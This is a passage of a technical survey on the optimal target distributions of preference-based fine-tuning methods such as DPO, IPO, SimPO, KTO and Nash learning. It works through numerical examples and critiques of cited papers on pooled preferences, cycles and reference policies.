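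They also claim that DPO corresponds to minimising KL(π*‖π). The direction of the divergence is correct within each pair, where DPO minimises KL(p‖q) with the true probabilities first, but DPO doesn't in general minimise KL(π*‖π) over whole responses. In Gopalan and colleagues' example at β = 1, KL(π*‖π) is smallest at θ = −0.68, while DPO's solution can be anywhere from −2 to 1, depending on which pairs raters compared. DPO's errors under limited capacity therefore depend on the dataset rather than following a general tendency to cover peaks.

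### Why reinforcement learning may help without new labels

When RLHF and DPO use the same preference pairs, the responses that PPO samples add no information about what people want, because the reward model that scores them learned about preferences only from those pairs. Why, then, might RLHF's extra stage help?

According to Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues hypothesize that judging a response may be easier than writing one, and that two-stage training can exploit the difference. If the true reward is simpler than the optimal policy, a reward model can learn the reward from fewer labels. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies the model can represent.

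The way language models produce text gives a reason to expect such a difference. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy must choose the first token before the rest exists. To match π*, it has to raise or lower that token's probability according to

β·log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over the ways π_ref would finish the response. Suppose the first token in the running example decides between A and "not A". The reward model needs only the rewards 1 and 2 for B and C. At β = 1, the policy needs the value 1.36 for "not A", which also depends on how often the reference policy produces B and C. A different reference policy would change this number even if everyone's preferences stayed the same.

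Shi and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for responses of two tokens. The reward depends on only k of the first token's d features, where k is much smaller than d. With n labels, the squared error of a reward model that uses only a few features shrinks like k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

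The advantage depends on building in the assumption that few features matter and finding the best small set of them, which usually takes too much computation to be practical. An estimator that needs less computation has a weaker proven bound, √(k·log(d)/n). The lower bound on DPO's error requires n to be at least of order d², and in that range this weaker bound is larger than d/n. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for a reward model that is practical to compute, although such a model may still have one.

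In experiments with GPT-2-Large and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. This result fits the hypothesis more directly than a comparison of PPO and DPO would, because measuring it involves no sampling from the policy.

Evidence is mixed on whether fresh samples help by themselves. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Swamy and colleagues with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, in which online DPO did only slightly better than ordinary DPO. They attribute this to the policy's limited capacity. By contrast, Xu and colleagues greatly improved safety on SafeRLHF with repeated rounds of DPO. Fresh samples can fill gaps in coverage, but they can't enlarge a policy class that doesn't contain π*.

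## Where do IPO, KTO, SimPO and other variants converge?

Variants of DPO usually converge to a distribution other than the tilted one. Some replace the reward with a different measure of preference, some replace the KL penalty, and some drop the reference policy. For most of them, small changes to the derivation of π* give the new target.

### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the objective in terms of preference probabilities instead of rewards. Let μ be the comparison policy, which supplies both responses in each training pair, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that y beats y′. Their family of objectives, ΨPO, maximises

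E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from μ, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. For a given y, averaging Ψ over μ gives a single number g(y). This number takes the place of the reward, so the target is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/β).

If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every response, so it cancels when the policy is normalized, and the target is π*, as for RLHF and DPO.

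The log-odds heavily weight near-certain preferences. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so β has no effect on DPO's target when labels are unanimous.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this by leaving the probability as it is, with Ψ(q) = q. Then g(y) is the win rate of y against μ, written w(y), and the target is

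π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/β).

In the running example with a uniform μ, and with ties against identical responses counted as half a win, the targets are:

| Response | Win rate | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.296 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.279 | 0.00000001 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.329 | 0.262 | 0.378 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.704 | 0.134 | 0.670 | 0.343 | 0.9999 |

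In this example, one unit of reward corresponds to only 0.204 of win rate, so IPO at β = 0.1 has almost the same target as RLHF at β = 0.5. A developer who switches from DPO to IPO and keeps the same β is therefore training toward a policy much closer to the reference model.

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can multiply the reference odds between two responses by at most exp(1/β). β therefore still controls how far the policy moves when raters always prefer one response to another. For example, if they always prefer C to B and B to A, IPO's target probabilities for A, B and C are (0.494, 0.345, 0.161) at β = 1 and (0.007, 0.096, 0.897) at β = 0.1.

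### What the IPO loss fits

IPO trains on preference pairs with a squared error. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response against the other, relative to the reference policy. The loss is

(m − 1/(2β))².

When the same response always wins, the loss is smallest when the shift in its favour, m, is 1/(2β), and larger shifts increase the loss. If the response wins with probability p, the best shift for that pair alone is (p − ½)/β.

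With three responses, IPO's best shifts for each pair can be inconsistent. At β = 1 in the running example, they are 0.231 for B over A, 0.231 for C over B and 0.381 for C over A. But the shift for C over A must equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.462. With uniform μ, the least-squares compromise is 0.204, 0.204 and 0.408, which are the differences in win rate. DPO has no such conflict under the Bradley-Terry model, because the reward gaps of 1 and 1 add up to the gap of 2 between C and A.

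IPO's target therefore depends on how often each pair occurs, even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Dropping every comparison between A and C does not change DPO's optimum, but it changes IPO's shifts to 0.231, 0.231 and 0.462. The win-rate formula no longer applies then, because it assumes that each pair's two responses are drawn independently from μ. The proof that the optimum is unique also requires μ and π_ref to cover the same responses.

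Despite these differences, IPO and DPO agree on which responses deserve a boost. At DPO's optimum, with independent draws from μ, the fitted rewards satisfy

Σ μ(y′)·σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = w(y).

The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate has a higher fitted reward. With a uniform reference policy, the two methods rank all responses in the same order, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model holds.

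This makes one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' results puzzling. In an example with four responses and β = 0.1, they report that IPO favours a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favours one that beats a single rival 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two. Counting ties with identical responses, the two responses have average win rates of 69% and 50%. If all pairs are equally common, DPO's exact optimum also favours the first response, so the difference must come from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

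### The choice of comparison policy

At β = 0.1, IPO's target gives C 67% when μ is uniform, about 55% when nearly all the sampled responses are A, and about 70% when nearly all of them are C. The target changes with μ because the logistic function flattens at high and low probabilities. B and C both usually beat A, so their win rates against A differ by only 0.150, compared with 0.231 against C.

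In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this dependence in general. They prove that, with a uniform reference policy, no fixed μ guarantees that a response that beats every other one head to head will get the highest probability. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, and Y beats Z 99% of the time. Against responses sampled from a uniform μ, Y wins 66% of the time and X wins 51%, so IPO favours Y, and so does DPO by the ranking argument above.

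They also prove that whenever such a winner exists, it ranks first under some μ. Sampling the winner often enough achieves this, because every other response loses to it. In this example, X would have to make up about 96% of the samples, with Y and Z sharing the rest. Choosing that μ would require already knowing that X was the winner, and Chen and colleagues leave the problem of finding a good μ to future work.

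The Bradley-Terry model rules out these reversals. It belongs to a class that Chen and colleagues call strongly transitive, meaning that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X beats Z at least as often as X beats Y or Y beats Z. For this class, IPO ranks the responses correctly under every μ, but μ still affects how far apart it places them. When a few good responses compete and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them, shifting μ towards the better responses widens the gaps among the good ones, which reduces diversity.

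### Repeated rounds of IPO

Chen and colleagues model repeated training in which a share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy π_t. The reference policy for the next round is proportional to π_t^α·π_ref^(1−α), so it ranges from the original reference at α = 0 to the current policy at α = 1.

If the process settles, with α below 1, its final policy must satisfy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w(y)/(β(1 − α))),

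where w is the win rate against the final mixture of samples. Partly updating the reference therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by 1 − α. In the running example at β = 0.1, sampling only from the latest policy while keeping the original reference gives C 70%, hardly more than the 67% under a uniform μ. Setting α = 0.5 as well raises C to 97%.

Chen and colleagues prove that at α = 1 the policy eventually collapses onto the top response, provided that preferences are strongly transitive and no two neighbouring responses have identical win probabilities. For α below 1, they prove that the top response's probability approaches one as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. They conclude that a more diverse reference policy can't fundamentally prevent concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. This conclusion holds at α = 1, but for smaller α the equation above still contains π_ref at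 full weight, and a larger β limits the concentration. Their bound also contains the factor 1 − λ, so it is of little use for fully on-policy sampling.

When preferences form a cycle, the process may never converge. If each of three responses beats the next in the cycle 75% of the time, and all samples come from the latest policy, the policy oscillates for β below 0.144, even with a fixed reference. Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence. In the running example with a fixed reference, any β above 0.25 satisfies this condition, although the process in that example also converges at 0.1.

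To test the theory, they built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, and applied the formula for up to 3,000 rounds without training a language model. Oscillation grew with α and with λ/β on the 118 cyclic tables, and diversity fell on the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. The formula therefore behaved as predicted on realistic numbers, but the tables are poor evidence of how common cycles are, because each pair of responses was scored on its own randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, which can create cycles by itself.

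### Replacing the KL penalty

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. With u = π(y)/π_ref(y), an f-divergence is the average of a convex function f(u) over responses from the reference policy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extend DPO to this family. Setting the derivative of the penalised objective to zero gives r(y) − β·f′(u) = λ, so the target is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·(f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β),

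where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO's loss changes accordingly: β·f′(u) replaces β·log u as the implicit reward, and λ cancels within each pair.

| Penalty | f′(u) | Target at β = 1 | Can it remove a response? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | log u + 1 | (0.279, 0.378, 0.343) | No |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | −1/u | (0.272, 0.248, 0.480) | No |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | (0.082, 0.145, 0.773) | No |
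| Chi-squared, f = ½(u − 1)² | u − 1 | (0.300, 0.450, 0.250) | Yes |
| Chi-squared plus KL(π‖π_ref) | u + log u | (0.446, 0.370, 0.184) | No |

Some of the variation in the table is only in scale. For small departures from the reference policy, the Jensen-Shannon penalty as defined here is half the KL penalty, and the combined penalty in the last row is twice the KL penalty.

Whether a target can give a response zero probability depends on the slope of f at u = 0. Under the KL penalty, the slope goes to minus infinity, so removing the last of a response's probability always adds more penalty than reward. The chi-squared slope at zero is only −1. In the running example, the chi-squared target multiplies A's reference probability by 1 − 0.5/β, which reaches zero at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, B's probability is also zero and C has all the probability. Total variation also has a finite slope. At β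 = 1.5, its target is (0, 0.3, 0.7), which moves all of A's probability to C and leaves B's unchanged.

The derivation of a DPO-style loss fails if the policy gives a response zero probability. Lowering that response's reward further doesn't change the policy, so its reward can't be recovered from the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to divergences whose slope is not finite at zero.

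### χPO and rare responses

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the chi-squared divergence as a more aggressive regulariser than KL. In the running example at β = 0.1, it is less restrictive than KL, but no response in that example can become more than ten times as likely as C was at the start. The difference between the two divergences is large when responses are rare.

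*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces χPO, which uses the combined penalty in the table's last row. χPO changes DPO's code mainly by replacing log u with u + log u, though it also clips the difference in implicit rewards. The logarithm dominates when u is small and keeps every response possible, while the linear term dominates when u is large, so a response's gain in probability grows roughly in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially.

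Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, and a reward model scores it 2 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, the KL target gives this response a probability of 99.8%, while the χPO target raises it only to about 18 in a million. The χPO target therefore prevents the policy from almost always giving a wrongly rewarded response if the score of 2 is a mistake, but it also keeps the best response rare if the score is correct. The penalty can't distinguish the two cases. Its rationale is that data drawn from the reference policy contain little evidence about rare responses.

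Huang and colleagues derive a guarantee from this using the coverage coefficient, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses from π. In the running example, it is 1.8 for the RLHF target at β = 1 and 10 for a policy that always answers C. With a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most an amount that scales with √(coverage/n), where coverage is the chosen policy's coefficient and n is the number of labelled pairs. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy the model can represent. In one constructed example, DPO either exploits errors in the reward or stays too close to the reference policy at every β, while χPO can avoid both.

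The guarantee requires Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs drawn from π_ref, bounded rewards and a model that can represent the χPO target. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy chosen for comparison, which the developer may not know. If β is set without knowing the coverage, the shortfall scales with coverage instead of its square root. The bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 55 in the running example. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that χPO degrades gradually as coverage worsens than for estimating how many labels a real run needs.

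Adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't give the same protection. Huang and colleagues show that earlier guarantees for that approach don't apply to language models, because those guarantees require the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in it.

### Dropping the reference policy

A reference-free loss uses β·log π(y) as the implicit reward, with no division by π_ref. Without any adjustment for length, this is DPO with a uniform reference policy, so under the Bradley-Terry model its target is

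π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/β).

At β = 1 the running example gives (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). The low reference probability of C no longer matters.

This looks like an improvement with three sensible responses, but a language model can also write nonsense. Before applying the reward, the target gives equal weight to all of GPT-2's roughly 10^113 possible 24-token continuations. Unless nonsense scores about 260β lower than good text, it will take up most of the target's probability because there is so much of it. Preference pairs seldom contain nonsense, so the data provide no such scores. In practice, a reference-free method depends on starting from a fluent model and stopping before it moves too far.

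SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, is reference-free and uses the average log-probability per token, (β/|y|)·log π(y), where |y| is the number of tokens. It also subtracts a margin γ from the gap between the two implicit rewards. Its loss is

−log σ((β/|y_w|)·log π(y_w) − (β/|y_l|)·log π(y_l) − γ).

With γ = 0 and Bradley-Terry preferences, the implicit reward must equal r(y) plus a constant c, which gives the target

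π(y) = exp(|y|·(r(y) + c)/β).

If A and B are one token long and C is two, this is (0.106, 0.287, 0.608) at β = 1. Two responses with the same reward have the same average probability per token, so the longer one is less likely overall. If a 100-token response has a probability of 10^−20, a 200-token response with the same reward has a probability of 10^−40. Without the length adjustment, the two would be equally likely, so the model would have to give the longer one higher per-token probabilities. This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that removing the adjustment led to longer, worse text.

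Preferences also sharpen as responses get longer, because a reward gap of d between two responses of n tokens each changes their log-odds by n·d/β. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2 and 2.5, which is higher than DPO's usual values, but for 100-token responses, β = 2 produces the same tilt as an ordinary coefficient of 0.02.

R-DPO, one of the methods compared with SimPO, handles length differently. It keeps the reference policy and adds α·|y_w| − α·|y_l| inside DPO's logistic function. Its target is the ordinary tilted distribution for the reward r(y) − α·|y|, which penalizes each token by α.

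### The effect of a margin

SimPO's margin exaggerates differences in reward. At γ = 1, fitting a single pair with a true gap of 1 gives an implicit gap of 1.65, and a true gap of 2 gives 2.88. For three responses with rewards spaced 1 apart, the two smaller gaps sum to 3.30 rather than 2.88, so no policy can fit all three pairs exactly and, as with IPO, the target depends on which pairs raters compared. If each response is one token long and all pairs are equally common, adding a margin of 1 changes the target at β = 1 from (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) to (0.036, 0.170, 0.794). A developer could get a similar result by lowering β.

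Meng and colleagues liken SimPO's margin to IPO's, but the two have different effects when labels are unanimous. IPO's squared loss penalises a gap above 1/(2β), while SimPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows past γ, so unanimous labels push the gap up without limit, as in DPO. SLiC-HF's loss is zero once the log-probability gap reaches a threshold δ. Leaving aside its supervised term, the best gap for a single pair is δ however strong the preference is, whether the better response wins 51% or 99% of the time.

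SimPO outperformed DPO, KTO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2. When training started from a base Mistral-7B model, the length-corrected win rates were 21.5% for SimPO, 15.1% for DPO, 13.1% for KTO and 11.8% for IPO. When it started from an instruction-tuned Mistral model, they were 32.1%, 26.8%, 24.5% and 20.3%. IPO's better-behaved target didn't give it an advantage in either setting. On MT-Bench, SimPO and DPO were nearly level.

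Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's success to matching the training reward to the likelihood that guides generation. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also presents the match between reward and likelihood as SimPO's advantage over DPO. But DPO's target is supposed to keep some of the reference policy's ranking, so a mismatch doesn't mean DPO has missed its target. SimPO also has no KL penalty, and Meng and colleagues credit a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models for keeping it close to its starting point. Its results may therefore reflect a short run from a good model more than the target above.

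### What is known about KTO's optimum

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *KTO*). Its loss is inspired by prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. A desirable response contributes σ(β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀)) to the value that training maximises, and an undesirable one contributes the same expression with the sign inside σ reversed. The reference point z₀ is KL(π‖π_ref), which training treats as a constant when it computes the gradient.

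"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" proves that examples with extreme implicit rewards have almost no effect on the gradient, which protects KTO from some mislabelled data but may also make it ignore hard examples. Another theorem shows that when two responses have conflicting labels, DPO's optimum can leave the minority's choice more likely, as with B and C at β = 1, whereas a KTO update raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the minority's. But a DPO update from the reference policy does that too. The theorem compares DPO's optimum with a KTO update, and it doesn't identify KTO's optimum.

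Part of the answer follows from the loss. Suppose raters mark a response desirable in a share q of its labels, and both kinds of label have equal weight. Because σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the response's average contribution to the value is, up to a constant,

(2q − 1)·σ(β·(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − z₀)).

At every β, this rises with the response's probability if q is above one half and falls with it if q is below one half. If the model can adjust each response's probability separately and some responses are mostly desirable, training keeps pushing the probabilities of the mostly undesirable ones towards zero.

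Ethayarajh and colleagues convert a preference pair into KTO data by labelling the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. If all pairs in the running example are equally common, A is labelled desirable 19% of the time, B 50% and C 81%. Exact KTO training approaches a policy that always answers C at any β, while DPO trained on the same labels at β = 1 answers C 34% of the time.

When several responses are mostly desirable, how the policy divides probability among them depends on β, the reference policy and how often each response appears in the data. The condition for a stationary policy has π on both sides, and the published theorems don't establish whether it has a single solution. Implementations complicate this further by estimating z₀ from prompts paired with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

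β still matters in real runs, which stop long before any such limit. In one comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7B model for a single pass over UltraFeedback. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 54.0% with KTO at β = 0.01, 53.5% at 0.1 and 45.0% at 0.5, compared with 40.0% for DPO. Removing z₀ at β = 0.1 lowered KTO's score to 49.5%.

### The targets compared

The table assumes unlimited data, exact optimisation and a model that can represent any policy. It also assumes that comparisons link all the responses.

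| Method | Further assumptions | Target | Role of β | Role of π_ref | Role of the sampling policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF, DPO | Bradley-Terry | ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β) | Sets the tilt, but has no force on unanimous labels | Multiplies the tilt | None |
| IPO | Pairs drawn independently from μ | ∝ π_ref·exp(w/β) | Limits the tilt even on unanimous labels | Multiplies the tilt | Determines the win rates w |
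| DPO with another f-divergence | Bradley-Terry, no finite slope at zero | π_ref·(f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β) | Sets the tilt, whose shape depends on f | Multiplies the tilt | None |
| χPO | Bradley-Terry, no active clipping | As above, with f′(u) = u + log u | Keeps large gains roughly proportional to r/β | Multiplies the tilt | None on the target, but the guarantee needs samples from π_ref |
| Reference-free loss | Bradley-Terry | ∝ exp(r/β) | Sets how sharply reward counts | None | None |
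| SimPO, γ = 0 | Bradley-Terry | exp(\|y\|·(r + c)/β) | Sets how sharply reward counts per token | None | None, but it matters when γ > 0 |
| KTO | Equal label weights, some responses mostly desirable | Zero for mostly undesirable responses, otherwise no simple formula | Affects only the split among mostly desirable responses | Affects the same split | Affects the same split, and which responses count as desirable when labels come from pairs |

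## What is the target when preferences conflict or form cycles?

Most of the targets so far assume that a single reward function produced all the labels. But preference datasets pool many people's choices, and the reward model gets no information about who made each one.

### Pooled labels and the Borda rule

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Each rater always follows their own ranking. X then beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and Y always beats Z.

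If all three pairs are equally common, X wins 60% of its comparisons, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are 1.24 for X, 1.55 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y comes first even though most raters prefer X to Y. The ranking follows average win rates, as it does at DPO's optimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that this is the Borda rule from voting theory.

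With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the tilted distribution gives Y a probability of 95.5% and X 4.5%. If raters had never seen Z, X would have a reward lead of log 1.5, and the target would give X 98.3%. In both cases the tilt turns a modest reward lead into near certainty, and Z determines whether X or Y leads, even though the policy almost never produces Z. X also has the higher fitted reward if more than half of the comparisons are between X and Y and the other two pairs are equally common.

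The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% group claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's average win rate would fall to 40% and X would come first.

### Comparisons don't record how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The students who need the money lose much more from this than the majority gains.

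Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, for an average gain of 1.2. If the 20% gained only 2, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but the labels would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The fitted reward does recover it if the differences between people act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. The grant example violates that condition because a few people care much more than the rest.

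They propose fitting a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score, so that a wide distribution indicates disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the labels marked the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, with little change in accuracy on helpfulness. This method gives a low score to a response that one group of labels strongly rejects, even if the other group likes it, which helps here but would also penalise the Pell Grant information.

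### Matching the shares in which people choose

A different aim is for the policy to give each response as often as people would choose it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching and define it by

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)).

In the running example, this is the (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) that a Bradley-Terry rater would choose from all three responses.

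The tilted distribution equals this policy only if π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) is proportional to exp(r(y)). Taking logarithms gives the condition

log π_ref(y) = (1 − 1/β)·r(y) + constant.

This holds for all rewards only if β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Other combinations can match by coincidence, such as β = 2 with a reference policy proportional to exp(r/2). In the running example, no β matches exactly, but β = 0.5 comes close, giving (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), because the stronger tilt happens to offset the reference policy's bias against C.

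Xiao and colleagues derive the penalty on a response's probability that produces matching in general. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is log π(y), so the objective becomes E[r(y) − log π(y)], the expected reward plus the policy's entropy. Slocum and colleagues' objective reduces to this when its entropy weight is 1 and its reference weight is 0.

A policy can match a fitted reward and still not match people's choices. In the example with X, Y and Z, 60% of raters would choose X from the full set and 40% would choose Y. The policy that matches the pooled reward gives X 38%, Y 51% and Z 11%, although nobody's first choice is Z. The policy's shares match the raters' choices only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the population.

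### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. In their extreme case, the reference policy gives one of two responses zero probability, so the target policy does too. To see how close real models come to this, they sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and compared the responses' probabilities. The reference model often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that differences in response length explain this.

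That explanation weakens the case for calling the imbalance a bias against minority opinions. The formula applies to texts rather than to the things people hold opinions about, such as drinks. Suppose people are evenly split between coffee and tea, and the model can recommend coffee in three ways but tea in only one. If all four texts have the same reward, the preference-matching policy recommends coffee 75% of the time. A reference policy that divides probability sensibly among the wordings could bring the recommendations closer to an even split.

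A larger problem is that models trained toward this target, as with other reference-free targets, can produce nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with the pure matching objective, it produced unreadable text. The text's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own tokens lower probabilities, was 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF.

Their remedy uses the entropy term only for responses whose reference probability is above a threshold, and the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 for the rest. The target is proportional to exp(r) above the threshold and to π_ref·exp(r) below it. In the running example, a threshold of 0.2 gives a target of (0.224, 0.610, 0.166). The odds between A and B match the raters' preferences, but C, the best response, falls below the threshold and is even less likely than under the ordinary target at β = 1.

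In the experiments, the thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. They presumably apply to single tokens, since a response of a hundred tokens rarely has a total probability as high as 0.1. Common tokens then incur no penalty under the reference policy, which removes most of its bias toward short responses. This may be why the average length more than doubled in the comparison below.

Xiao and colleagues measured matching on pairs of responses by computing the KL divergence from the policy's relative probabilities to the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 under their method at β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3, while the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. At β = 0.1 the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33 at best. Both of their method's results are still far from zero, and they measure agreement with a reward model rather than with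 the people who supplied the labels.

### Soft Preference Optimization

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar target without a reward model. Its loss on a preference pair is

−(1/α)·log[π(y_w)^α / (π(y_w)^α + π(y_l)^α)].

This is a reference-free loss with α in place of β, so under the Bradley-Terry model and with full coverage its target is proportional to exp(r/α). Setting α = 1 gives preference matching. The loss has the same form as a Bradley-Terry fit with α·log π as the reward, so labels from conflicting groups again produce the Borda ranking, even though the paper stresses that the method doesn't assume an underlying reward.

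The full method adds a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, estimated from the policy's own samples as in HyPO, but the theorem about the target covers only the preference loss. In the running example, with α = 1, equal weight on the two terms and all pairs equally common, the full loss is lowest at about (0.38, 0.34, 0.28). This makes A the most likely response, whereas preference matching gives it 9%. The penalty therefore affects the final target more than one would expect from the softmax formula.

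In the experiments, a Llama-2-7B model trained with the method beat its supervised starting point 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% for DPO and 58.6% for IPO, with each method judged at its best epoch. After correction for length, the figures were 56.3%, 51.3% and 49.6%. A simpler version of the method won 60.8% of the time, and between 54.1% and 59.9% when its KL penalty was replaced by a regulariser computed only on the dataset. These results support penalising the policy on its own samples, although this requires generating them. Because the experiments compared quality rather than shares, they provide no evidence that the trained model reproduced anyone's preferences.

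### Should a model reproduce disagreement?

Xiao and colleagues motivate matching with the example of a restaurant chain that asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The right decision may depend on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, and a model that always reports the majority view hides that split. They want matching only for questions of opinion, because on factual questions it would reproduce the raters' mistakes.

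Even on matters of opinion, a policy that matches the split in preferences can please fewer users than one that always gives the majority's answer, if each user sees only one response. Suppose 60% of users want X, 40% want Y and the model can't tell them apart. Always answering X pleases 60% of users, while answering X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time pleases 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. But the matching policy gives users in the minority what they want 40% of the time, and always answering X never does. Which policy is better depends on whether the aim is to please as many users as possible, treat groups more evenly or describe a population accurately, and that aim can't be determined from the preference labels.

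### Cycles and the Nash policy

Pooling can also produce preferences that no reward function can represent. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Each group is consistent, but two thirds of raters prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z and two thirds prefer Z to X. A reward function would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X), which is impossible. If all pairs are compared equally often, RLHF and DPO leave the reference policy unchanged, as they do for the cycle of single labels in the finite-data example.

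Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates how often people prefer the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This is a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

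A policy for the three-way cycle gives responses X, Y and Z with probabilities x, y and z. Its chance of winning is ½ + (z − y)/6 against an opponent that always answers X, ½ + (x − z)/6 against one that always answers Y, and ½ + (y − x)/6 against one that always answers Z. All three are at least one half only if x = y = z, so the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. It wins exactly half of its comparisons with every opponent, whereas a policy that always gives the same response loses two thirds of its comparisons with some opponent.

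Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures represent diverse preferences better than RLHF does, but they compare against a target with no KL penalty. In a slightly uneven version of the cycle, the reward model gives one response a tiny lead, and maximising the reward puts all the probability on it. If one of the three groups in their example is one percentage point smaller than a third and the other two are half a point larger, the fitted rewards are only about 0.01 apart. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, RLHF instead gives the responses 37%, 33% and 30%, not far from the Nash policy's 34%, 32% and 34%.

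The Nash policy mixes answers because preferences form cycles, not because people disagree. In the earlier 60/40 example, X beats both alternatives, so the Nash policy always answers X, and it would do the same if X won by 51% to 49%.

### The KL-regularised game

Munos and colleagues also define a version of the game with a KL penalty for each player. The first player's payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π′‖π_ref).

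The last term doesn't depend on π. Against a fixed opponent, the first player therefore has IPO's objective with π′ as the comparison policy. At equilibrium the policy must be the best reply to itself, which gives the same condition as repeated rounds of IPO with a fixed reference policy and samples only from the latest policy:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(w_π(y)/β),

where w_π(y) is the win rate of y against π. Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium exists and is unique.

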